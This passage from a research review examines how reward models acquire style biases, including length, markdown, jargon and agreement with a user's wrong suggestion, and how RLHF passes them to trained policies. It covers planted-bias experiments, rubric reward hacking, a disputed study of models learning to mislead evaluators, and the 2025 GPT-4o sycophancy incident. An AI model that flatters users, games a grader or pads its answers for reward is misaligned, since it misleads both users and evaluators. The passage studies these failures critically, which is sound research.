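| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 | 51.0 | 11.7 |

Even the best model in this test, Skywork-Qwen-8B, switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one in nearly a quarter of cases. DeBERTa agreed with wrong suggestions about as often as with right ones. Its accuracy on these questions is close to chance, so many of the answers it got right without a suggestion were probably right by luck, and restricting the test to those questions does little to isolate its bias.

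Before the user suggested an answer, each reward model had scored the correct answer highest on all of these questions. Yet when the user suggested the correct answer, Skywork-Llama-8B failed to agree in about 11% of cases. A preference for agreement can't explain this, so the added sentence must also affect the scores in other ways, which may also explain some of the model's agreement with wrong suggestions. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length would be a useful control. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always agreed with correct suggestions, so its 58.3% rate of agreement with wrong ones is probably due mostly to a preference for agreement.

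Correct suggestions can also help. When AllenAI-Llama-8B got a question wrong by itself, it accepted a correct suggestion in 70% to 96% of cases, depending on the collection, compared with 27% to 50% for Skywork-Llama-8B. A developer who expects well-informed users might therefore tolerate more agreement than one who expects users with misconceptions.

The preference for agreement doesn't extend to every kind of sycophancy. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested opinion questions, the reward models chose the agreeable or flattering answer no more often than people, who chose it about half the time. LLM judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. So an evaluator can treat flattery much as people do and still score a false answer higher because the user suggested it.

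Reward models may not be the only source of sycophancy in language models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 open checkpoints from five lineages. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every fine-tuned checkpoint showed this behaviour. The fine-tuning included learning from example answers as well as from preferences, so the result is consistent with reward models contributing to sycophancy but does not show that they do.

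### The order of the options

Reward models can also favor an answer because of where the question lists it. Fein and colleagues added a sentence such as "The answer is either Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, or Perth" to questions and moved the correct option from first place to last. The answer stayed the same, so this isn't strictly a style bias, but it could affect training in a similar way. If someone asks whether to travel by train, bus or plane, a policy could earn a higher reward just by recommending the train, because it is listed first.

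DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct option came last, and the four recent models generally did better when it came first. The gaps were often largest in school mathematics, at 37.2 points for DeBERTa, 24.3 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 18.2 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's gap was at most 3.1 points on the other three collections.

The researchers also tested ordinary multiple-choice questions with options labeled A to D. They report differences between positions of 2% to 28%, which appear to be standard deviations of accuracy over the four positions. In the detailed results, the standard deviation ranges from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on academic subjects to 27.7 for DeBERTa on school mathematics. The gap between the best and worst positions is larger, since a standard deviation of 27.7 over four values implies a gap of at least 48 points.

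For most of the models, wrong suggestions were also most effective in school mathematics, where a reward model has to score a bare number without any working. Its scores may favour the correct answer less strongly than on factual questions, so a suggestion in the prompt would be more likely to change the result.

### Repeating the words of the prompt

An answer can look relevant because it repeats the question. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" shares five of its six words with "What is the capital of Australia?", whereas "Canberra" shares none. Shinoda and colleagues measured this overlap as the share of an answer's tokens that also appear in the prompt. They took the idea from research on language understanding, where models comparing two texts often use shared words as a shortcut.

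The effect of overlap on reward models seems small. GRM-gemma2-2B was right on 92.2% of RewardBench pairs when the better answer had more overlap and 89.9% when it had less. The 70-billion-parameter model was right on 97.4% and 95.7%. FsfairX was less accurate when the better answer had more overlap (79.5%) than when it had less (82.5%).

Length may explain the reversal. The measure divides by the number of tokens in the answer, so longer answers tend to have less overlap. FsfairX is also much more accurate when the better answer is longer. Nobody in these experiments rewrote answers to change only the overlap, so its own effect remains uncertain.

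### Which preferences do people share?

A reward model's preference for a feature is less worrying if users share it. Zhang and colleagues compared chosen and rejected answers in several preference datasets and found that both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 also tended to choose answers with emojis and links, but people didn't. A common weakness of such comparisons is that well-formatted answers may also be better in other respects.

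Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs are more informative because people and reward models judged the same texts. For structure, one answer gave the benefits of exercise in a sentence and the other in a numbered list. For jargon, the plain answer about exercise used the phrase "helps maintain healthy blood pressure", while the other used "hemodynamic homeostasis".

People and reward models preferred structured answers at about the same rate, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. With jargon, the reward models chose the more technical answer much more often than people did. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, while choosing at random would have led to disagreement on about half. Their choices therefore seemed unrelated to whether people found the jargon appropriate.

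Reward models may learn to favour jargon from their training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, labellers chose it 54.4% of the time, but people liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with expertise, so labellers may choose those answers for their substance, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward the terms themselves. The rewritten answers contain unnecessary technical terms. However, the human judges were online workers reading answers to short general questions, and specialists might tolerate jargon more.

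For structure, the labels and the test agree. The structured answer won 65.5% of the training comparisons in which only one answer was structured, and people also preferred structure in the rewritten pairs. But a reward model can match people's average preference for lists and still fail on the questions where they would rather have a plain sentence. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time. If people also preferred it that often, an evaluator that always chose the structured answer would disagree with them on only about 11% of pairs, which is fewer than the reward models did.

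## How does a bias pass from preference data to the reward model and on to the trained model?

A style bias usually starts as a mild tendency in preference data. A reward model trained on that data can turn the tendency into a much more consistent preference, and the language model trained with it then learns to write in the style that scores well. Researchers have measured each step, though mostly in separate experiments and on small models.

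### Chosen answers are longer

Zhang and colleagues counted the words in the chosen and rejected answers of four preference datasets.

| Dataset | Who chose | Mean words, chosen | Mean words, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena (votes from Chatbot Arena) | People | 192 | 160 | +20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | +36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | +13% |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 167 | 140 | +19% |

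GPT-4 labeled both AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, yet the difference is nearly three times as large in AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's instructions matter. For UltraFeedback, it graded helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following separately, and the average grade decided the label. But the two datasets also contain different answers. AlpacaEval compares 258 language models with a fixed baseline model, so if the better models also write more, the chosen answers will be longer even if length itself doesn't affect GPT-4's labels.

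Averages like these don't show how often the longer answer is labeled the better one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) calculated this for three other datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT's labels come from people, and Stack's come from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers and was told to make one worse. The researchers then trained a reward model on each dataset and had it score eight answers to each prompt.

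| Dataset | "Pick the longer answer" agrees with the label | Accuracy of the reward model | Within-prompt correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the weakest preference for longer responses in its labels, but the scores of the reward model trained on it follow length most closely. That model is also the least accurate. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but the results suggest that a reward model relies more on length when it can't learn much else from the labels.

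### How a weak tendency becomes a strong rule

Reward models can show a stronger style preference in tests than labellers did, partly because even a small bonus decides a comparison when nothing else differs. In the Skywork data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, labellers chose structured answers over unstructured ones 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a score gap of log(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64 points. Suppose a reward model learns exactly this gap and adds 0.64 points to any answer with a list. A plain answer that is otherwise better by two points still wins. But if two answers differ only in the list, the one with the list wins every time, so the test shows a 100% preference even though the reward model hasn't exaggerated the 65.5% preference in the labels.

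This arithmetic doesn't explain every result. The labels also imply a small 0.18-point bonus for jargon, but the reward models chose the jargon-heavy version in slightly less than half of the rewritten pairs, presumably because the rewriting made those answers worse in other ways.

Length and layout are also easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for several passes over the data and recorded the reward gap, r(chosen) − r(rejected), for every training pair after each pass. For most pairs the average gap stayed close to zero, so the reward models learned little from them. The chosen answer was usually the longer one when the gap was large and positive, and the shorter one when the gap was large and negative, meaning the reward model was confidently wrong. A fairly small group of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, may therefore have influenced training disproportionately.

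If the chosen answer is always both more complete and longer, the labels can't separate the effect of completeness from that of length. Collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help, since this kind of ambiguity, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, doesn't depend on sample size. Only pairs in which one answer is more complete and the other is longer could separate the two effects.

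Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length difference. The correlation between the reward model's score and answer length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, so the imbalance in the labels apparently caused much of the length bias on those datasets. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Accuracy on WebGPT dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer pairs, but it also suggests that the original reward model had learned little besides length.

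### Planting a bias on purpose

Zhang and colleagues tested the step from data to reward model more directly by planting a bias in the data. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback in which one answer had a clearly better grade, and removed those that contained the pattern they were studying, either bold type or lists. Then they added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was a copy without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and gave it the same deletion test as the public reward models.

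| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold type | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Adding 0.7% means at most about 500 pairs. Adding 0.14% means at most about 100, which was enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists. The preference for bold type took more pairs to develop but ended up stronger.

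The experiment favored the planted bias in two ways. After the deletions, no other training pair contained the pattern, so nothing in the data contradicted the planted pairs. The researchers also made the planted pairs the same way as the test pairs. In ordinary data, some answers with lists lose to better plain answers, so a hundred one-sided pairs would probably matter less.

Ordinary data can produce a bias as strong as a planted one. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the unmodified UltraFeedback pairs, it gave the higher score to bold type in 89.0% of test pairs and to lists in 92.5%. Bold type appears in fewer than 2% of the answers in datasets like this one, so even a rare feature can acquire a consistent effect on the score.

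### What did PPO learn in 2023?

Singhal and colleagues ran the best-known study of the last step, from reward model to policy. They used PPO to train policies with 7 billion parameters against their three reward models. The policies are now old and small, and their answers were limited to 256 tokens, but the method for separating length from other improvements is still useful.

Reward can rise in two ways. The policy can write better answers of the same length, or it can shift toward lengths that already scored well. Suppose short answers score 1 and long ones 3, and the policy goes from 20% long answers to 80%. Its mean reward rises from 1.4 to 2.6, although neither kind of answer has improved. To tell the two apart, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the policy before and after PPO within each bucket:

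gain at equal length = Σ (n_b / N) × [mean reward after PPO in bucket b − mean reward before PPO in bucket b]

Here n_b is the number of answers in bucket b from both policies, and N is the total number of answers. Dividing this by the total gain in reward gives the share of the gain that doesn't depend on a change in length. In the example, this share is zero.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
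| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost the entire gain came with longer answers. On Stack, less of the gain did, probably because answers there were already close to the length limit before PPO.

The 2.0% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the answers before and after PPO differed so much in length that few buckets contained both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with three times the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. This kept the answers on WebGPT to about 120 tokens, and the share at equal length was 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. The conclusion for WebGPT and RLCD stays the same.

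The method also attributes improvements in content to length when the better answer is longer. In one WebGPT example, the question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the policy answered "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards it correctly chose the iron and aluminum nails, then discussed the other options at length and gave a muddled explanation of magnetism. The two answers fall into different length buckets, so the calculation attributes any reward gained from the correct choice to length. A low share at equal length therefore means that the gain came with longer answers, but the added words weren't necessarily padding.

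### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores the content of the answer:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They compared the resulting policies with the starting policy on 500 prompts per dataset, using a panel of LLM judges meant to imitate human annotators. As a control, they took the longest of eight answers from the starting policy.

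| Win rate against the starting policy (mean tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the length formula did as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. On WebGPT, it did so with answers half as long.

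The judges' preference for long answers is unlikely to fully explain this result. In the control, the longest of eight answers on WebGPT and RLCD was longer than the average answer from the policy trained on the formula, but it won only about half the time. Training for length must have changed the answers in some other way that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting policy caused this change. Repetitive filler would be improbable under that policy and so incur a large penalty, whereas adding description would reach the target length with a smaller one. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%, which fits this explanation, although the answers also grew to 163 tokens.

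As far as this panel of judges could tell, these reward models contributed little that a word count couldn't. This doesn't mean that RLHF only makes answers longer. A judge that checked facts might have found a difference between the two policies.

### Is the reward model to blame, or the algorithm?

Singhal and colleagues found evidence that the reward model causes the longer answers that earlier researchers had often dismissed as a side effect of PPO. They trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, for which a short refusal is often the best answer. Among answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and PPO against it did not lengthen the policy's answers. Switching to the balanced version of the Stack preference data shortened the policy's answers from 203 tokens to 148, and the resulting policy won 57% of comparisons against the one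 trained on the full data.

Changes to PPO itself had a weaker effect. These included a larger drift penalty, a penalty on length, rescaled rewards and the removal of long answers from training. Answers were usually shorter than under standard PPO, but they were still longer than before training, and the reward was always lower. Some runs with a length penalty failed to raise the reward at all. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the answers from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred them to the standard policy's answers 49% of the time. The standard policy's extra hundred tokens had raised its reward by about 0.3 points, but the judges showed no visible preference for the longer answers.

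DPO, which learns directly from the preference labels, also lengthened answers in Singhal and colleagues' tests. Answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

### Bold type and lists in trained policies

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their planted biases passed to the trained model. They started with Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model that already used a lot of bold type and many lists. It generated five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained the chat model on those pairs with DPO. All four reward models increased the use of both bold type and lists, including the one trained on data without the pattern. The reward models with planted biases generally increased the planted pattern more.

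The next runs started with a policy that hardly ever used bold type and a reward model with both biases deliberately added. Offline DPO labels all the answers once, before training. Iterative DPO splits the prompts into three rounds, and in each round the updated policy writes new answers for the reward model to label. PPO also trains on new answers throughout.

| Policy | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
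|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Fresh answers matter so much for a rare pattern because they can give DPO more pairs to learn it from. DPO can learn to prefer bold type only from prompts where at least one answer uses it. By a rough calculation, if 0.4% of answers have bold type and the policy writes five per prompt, only about 2% of prompts qualify. Once the share of answers with bold type reaches 4.2%, about 19% of prompts qualify, so the next round contains roughly ten times as many pairs that can teach the pattern. This calculation treats answers to the same prompt as independent. In reality, some prompts invite bold type more than others, which would lower both percentages of qualifying prompts. Offline DPO has no such second round. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the iterative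 policy was about as biased as the offline policy was after 60,000.

These online runs had no control with an unbiased reward model, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the planted pairs. Other researchers trained a policy by iterative DPO from the same starting point, using a reward model trained on a larger collection of ordinary preference data. 41.5% of that policy's answers had bold type, which suggests that planted pairs weren't necessary for an increase.

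Best-of-n sampling had a milder effect. With the reward model that had both planted biases, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The method can only select from answers the policy already writes, and those answers differ in content as well as format. This reward model scored the bold version of an identical answer higher 83% of the time, but it will often pick a plain answer that is better in other ways.

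The same preference can therefore produce quite different amounts of bold type depending on the algorithm, which complicates comparisons between fine-tuning methods.

### Checklists as rewards

A newer approach replaces the single score with a rubric, a checklist written for each prompt. An LLM judge, called the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

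reward = Σ w_k × g_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the verifier considers it met and 0 if not. A rubric seems a good defence against style bias because it states what counts. But the formula has a preference of its own when most criteria ask for something to be present.

If a rubric only gives points for including things, adding a sentence to an answer can raise the reward but almost never lower it. Suppose a rubric for the question of why Australia chose Canberra as its capital gives 5 points for mentioning the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, 3 for the federation of the colonies and 2 for the search for a site. A short, accurate answer about the rivalry gets 5 of the 10 points and scores 0.5. A long answer that mentions all three topics but gets two dates wrong scores 1.0, because no criterion covers the dates.

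Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in real rubrics. In their medical and scientific data, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria requiring something to be present and 8.6% to criteria requiring something to be absent. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Even with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges comparing the answers without it preferred the original model. Completeness had improved, but factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined.

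The trained policy's answers were longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' weight on presence is responsible, but they call their evidence correlational. Training the same policy on rubrics with more weight on absence or brevity would test this, but they don't report such a run.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers also had three stronger language models check the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to the verifier. In medicine, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. In about a fifth of all wrongly credited cases, the verifier had accepted an answer for covering the right general topic when the criterion required a precise claim. A vague answer that names many topics can evidently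 score well under a checklist too.

Two other papers describe features of rubrics that could add to the effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, because the formula only adds up weights. The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treat completeness as "Important" and conciseness as an "Optional" criterion to include only if brevity is valued.

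### More convincing, or more correct?

In the experiments so far, the policy learned a style that a reward model or verifier happened to favor. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025), Wen and colleagues made the stronger claim that RLHF made a policy better at convincing human evaluators without making it more correct, although nobody had trained it to mislead. The two tasks were programming and QuALITY, in which the policy reads a long story, chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice.

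ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* tried to build on this work and found problems in the code. The program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to answer the question in 86% to 88% of the examples. The reward model saw only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, not the story. In a reproduction of the original set-up, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time within a run, though the letter could differ between runs.

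A reward model without access to the story can judge an argument only by how plausible it sounds. The set-up therefore comes close to testing style alone, so it is not surprising that the policy became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. How far this result applies to ordinary RLHF depends on how often reward models lack the information they need to check an answer. According to the critics, Wen and colleagues defended the limits on what the reward model could read as realistic, because human evaluators often can't read everything either. The critics reply that the paper never mentions these limits and that a developer would normally treat them as bugs.

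When the critics gave both models the full story, the policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. But they had also switched to a newer language model and had the policy reason before answering. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept these changes and cut the stories again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly. The cut stories alone don't explain why accuracy fell as the reward rose in the original, because that decline didn't recur.

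The critique also has limits. It covers only one of the two reward models used for QuALITY, and the critics didn't repeat the human study. For the programming task, they found that the code truncated roughly a third of the prompts, but they didn't retrain the policy. The original result is therefore weak evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead, but the critique doesn't rule out that possibility. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in a deployed system, where the feedback came from users.

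### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

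OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company believes an update made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. It believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

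A small change in weights can reverse what a policy learns. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from user ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points, but if the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or scores.

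OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal. Other parts of the update may have contributed, including changes to how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The case is therefore good evidence that training on reward signals can make a deployed model much more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about which signal was responsible.

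OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please raters would have done well in it.

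## How do these biases change rankings of language models?

A style bias can change a ranking when two language models write in different styles and have similar quality. Take an invented reward model that adds 0.002 points for every word:

score = quality + 0.002 × words

| Invented model | Quality | Average words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 150 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.8 | 300 | 1.40 |

B leads by 0.1 points, although A would lead by 0.2 if both models wrote answers of the same length. More generally, suppose a reward model adds b points per unit of some feature f. The worse model B then overtakes the better model A when

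b × (f_B − f_A) > q_A − q_B

where q is quality. In the example the left side is 0.30 and the right side 0.20, so B leads whenever its answers are more than 100 words longer than A's. If both models write at the same length, the bias cancels out, however strong it is. A large gap in quality also protects the ranking. The risk is greatest for models of similar quality, and those are often the comparisons that people need a benchmark for.

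Testing on more prompts reduces random error but leaves the bias unchanged. A win rate can exaggerate the problem. If the numbers in the table hold for every prompt, B's lead of 0.1 points becomes a win rate of 100%. A reward model that penalizes length by 0.002 points per word would instead overstate A's lead, giving 0.5 points instead of 0.2.

### The same models under two reward models

Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard with a standard reward model, then with one they had trained to ignore bold type and lists. Both rankings use Elo ratings, which rise with each pairwise win and fall with each loss.

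| Model | Rank with standard reward model | Rank with debiased reward model | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| OpenPipe MoA (GPT-4 Turbo) | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Llama 3 8B, WPO version | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106 preview) | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 8 | −2 |

All four Llama models fell and the other four models rose, and 9 of the 28 possible pairs changed order. The WPO version of Llama 3 8B, a small model with extra preference training, still ranked above GPT-4 Turbo. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their reward model, which is built on Llama, favors answers from the Llama family. Malik and colleagues found the same tendency in other reward models, so removing the format bias probably did not remove this one.

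The test doesn't show that the second ranking is more accurate, because it includes no human ranking of the same eight models. The ratings also have no margins of error. In this set-up, a single comparison can move an Elo rating by up to 32 points, so closely matched models might swap places by chance. The two reward models may also differ in ways unrelated to formatting. Training a second standard reward model with a different random seed would show how much the ranking changes because of the seed alone.

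### A larger test with 184 models

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, used eight public reward models to rank 184 language models by their answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. They did this before and after correcting each score by subtracting the part that the answer's length would predict. They then compared the rankings with those from AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length, and with those from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

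The table shows the rank correlation with each of these references, averaged over the eight reward models. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order.

| Reference ranking | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Chatbot Arena, February 2024 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024, corrected for length | 0.85 | 0.92 |

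Some of the improvement in agreement with the first and last references is expected, because those rankings are also corrected for length. The uncorrected human votes are a more independent test. Agreement with them rose a lot for the February ranking but hardly at all for the August one, which includes more models. In August it fell for two of the eight reward models, from 0.905 to 0.882 for internlm2-7b-reward and from 0.868 to 0.822 for BTRM-Qwen2. If voters prefer long answers, that could explain the small gain in August, but it should have had the same effect in February.

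High rank correlations can also hide many reversals. Swapping first with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth, and seventh with eighth in a list of ten models would still leave a correlation of 0.95 with the original order. The correlation mostly reflects whether strong models rank above weak ones, which even a biased reward model usually gets right.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could improve its ranking by writing more. They had five models answer the prompts normally, concisely and verbosely, and measured how much each model's win rate varied relative to its average. The mean variation was between 15% and 38% for ten high-ranking reward models. For six of the ten, it was higher than with GPT-4 as the judge (28%). After the correction, it was between 9% and 12% for the eight reward models they corrected.

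This is good evidence that style affects rankings, because the language model stays the same and only the instruction changes. It doesn't isolate the effect of padding, though, since an instruction to be concise can also make a model leave out useful content.

### Models that reward models overrate

Human ratings can also reveal which models a reward model overrates. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used five reward models to score the AlpacaEval answers of 24 language models, then compared the average scores with the language models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. Models with higher Elo ratings generally scored higher, but some models scored far higher than their ratings would suggest. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model that researchers had fine-tuned with SimPO, a method related to DPO.

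Elo ratings imply a probability that voters will prefer one model's answer to another's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The SimPO model had a rating of 1216 and GPT-4o-mini one of 1272, so voters should prefer the SimPO model about 42% of the time. Zhu and colleagues measured how far a reward model's average predicted probability departs from this figure:

mismatch = | predicted − expected | / max(expected, 1 − expected)

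The mismatch was 0.64 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which implies a predicted probability of about 79%. This reward model therefore ranked the two models in the opposite order from human voters by a wide margin. Three of the other four reward models had a mismatch above 0.5, while BTRM-Qwen2 had only 0.16.

Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The SimPO model also won 72.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length, whereas the two models' Elo ratings imply that it would win about 45%.

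Zhu and colleagues note that the overrated models had all gone through preference optimization. When they scored all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection, many models trained this way reached the top 60 despite having only about 7 billion parameters. Most of these had no Chatbot Arena rating, so it isn't certain that voters would have ranked them lower.

Formatting may contribute to the Skywork reward model's preference for the SimPO model's answers over GPT-4o-mini's. In pairs of answers from these two models, the answers that the reward model scored higher contained emojis 2.4 times as often as those it scored lower, and bold type 1.2 times as often. But these counts can't show that emojis or bold type caused the preference. If the reward model scored the SimPO model's answers higher for some other reason, any feature more common in those answers would still appear more often among the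 higher-scoring answers.

Generative evaluators can make the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues had six of them compare answers from the SimPO model with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, on 1,000 prompts. Judging by the mismatch they report, Arena's ratings imply that DeepSeek-V3 should win about 71% of the time. Skywork-Critic, which learned from preference data, preferred DeepSeek-V3 in only 338 comparisons, while the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 preferred it in 762 and 783. The Qwen3-8B result suggests that reasoning helps. The DeepSeek-R1 result is weaker evidence because DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same developer.

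The CHARM correction subtracts a constant from the overrated model's scores so that the predicted win probability matches the Elo ratings. It then relabels about 20,000 pairs with the adjusted scores and trains the reward model further on them. The Skywork reward model's mismatch fell from 0.64 to 0.03, and its predictions also moved closer to the human ratings for two language models not used in the correction. Training on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes instead left the mismatch at 0.46 and lowered the average score on RM-Bench from 69.9 to 60.4.

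However, matching the ratings didn't consistently reduce style bias. After the correction, three of the five reward models became slightly less accurate on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. For example, GRM-llama3-8B-distill's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 48.3% on the hard comparisons but rose from 82.2% to 84.9% on the easy ones. This may be because the correction trains a reward model to match voters' preferences, including their preferences about style.

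### Rewards for familiar phrasing

Length and markdown are easy to count, but language models also differ in subtler habits of phrasing. Fein and colleagues measured these by asking how probable an answer is under a given language model compared with others. For each answer they calculated

familiarity to model m = s_m − median of s for the other models

where s is the answer's log-probability per byte of text. A positive value means that the wording is more typical of model m than of the rest. They did this for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 answers that 24 language models had written to 2,400 prompts. They then correlated familiarity with the scores of the five reward models from their other tests.

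| Reward model | Mean absolute correlation, ten models | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 | −0.23 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | +0.37 | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | +0.24 | +0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | +0.27 | +0.11 | +0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | +0.25 | +0.19 | −0.21 | +0.05 |

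The average correlation is weak (about 0.1), but each reward model has a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 with at least one language model's phrasing. A correlation of 0.37 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in the ranks of the scores. Even a weaker effect could affect a ranking if it shifts the scores of one model's answers in the same direction on most prompts.

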